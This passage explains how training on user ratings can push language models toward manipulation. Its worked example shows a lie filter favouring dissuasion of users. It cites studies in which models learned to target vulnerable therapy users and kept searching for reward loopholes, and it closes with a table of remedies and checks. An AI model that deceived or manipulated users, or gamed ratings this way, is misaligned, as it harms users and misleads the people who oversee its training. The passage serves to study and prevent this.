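A filter that blocks most lies can lead training to favour a subtler form of manipulation. Suppose that out of 100 attempts each, lying gets 90 thumbs up, talking the user out of booking gets 60 and admitting the error gets 30. If the filter vetoes 95% of the lies and 10% of the attempts to dissuade the user, that leaves 4.5 thumbs up for lying, 54 for dissuading and 30 for admitting the error, so training favours dissuading. For training to favour admitting the error, the filter would have to veto more than half of the attempts to dissuade users.

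A model can learn harmful behaviour even when a filter catches most harmful replies. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned it from the borderline conversations that got through.

Williams and colleagues also mixed general safety examples into the training data. This improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. General examples probably contain few conversations with the kind of vulnerable user the model had learned to target.

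Better filters or more specific safety examples might work well with larger models and real users. But in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules and found that larger penalties and other constraints on training slowed the search for loopholes without stopping it.

Companies that only give instructions to a finished model can use the method in *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model thinks through possible safety constraints before it acts, then generates and refines several candidate actions within those limits. The researchers report that this reduces the harmful side effects that appear when a model keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise a score. Because the method doesn't retrain the model, it leaves in place anything the model has already learned from ratings.

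### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Every remedy needs a check that doesn't rely on the measure the system was trained to raise.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps junk because people leave only later | Lengthen the horizon | Follow random groups for months, and measure changes in their opinions as well as their visits |
| The system removes content that people want | Count wanted items or solved problems, and use reversible steps such as a spam folder | Show people a random sample of what it removed and ask what they wanted |
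| The system gains by changing users, against the stated goal | Use a path-specific objective | Compare it with a system trained as if users could not change |
| Users change as a side effect | Limit the predicted shift, or change which posts the feed favours | Compare users with people randomly assigned to go without the system |
| Changed or misled users make the stated goal look achieved | Ask later about facts, and filter the training data | Ask users what they wanted beforehand, and test matched conversations with vulnerable and other users |
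| Something outside the system changed users | Leave the objective alone | Confirm that people without the system changed just as much |
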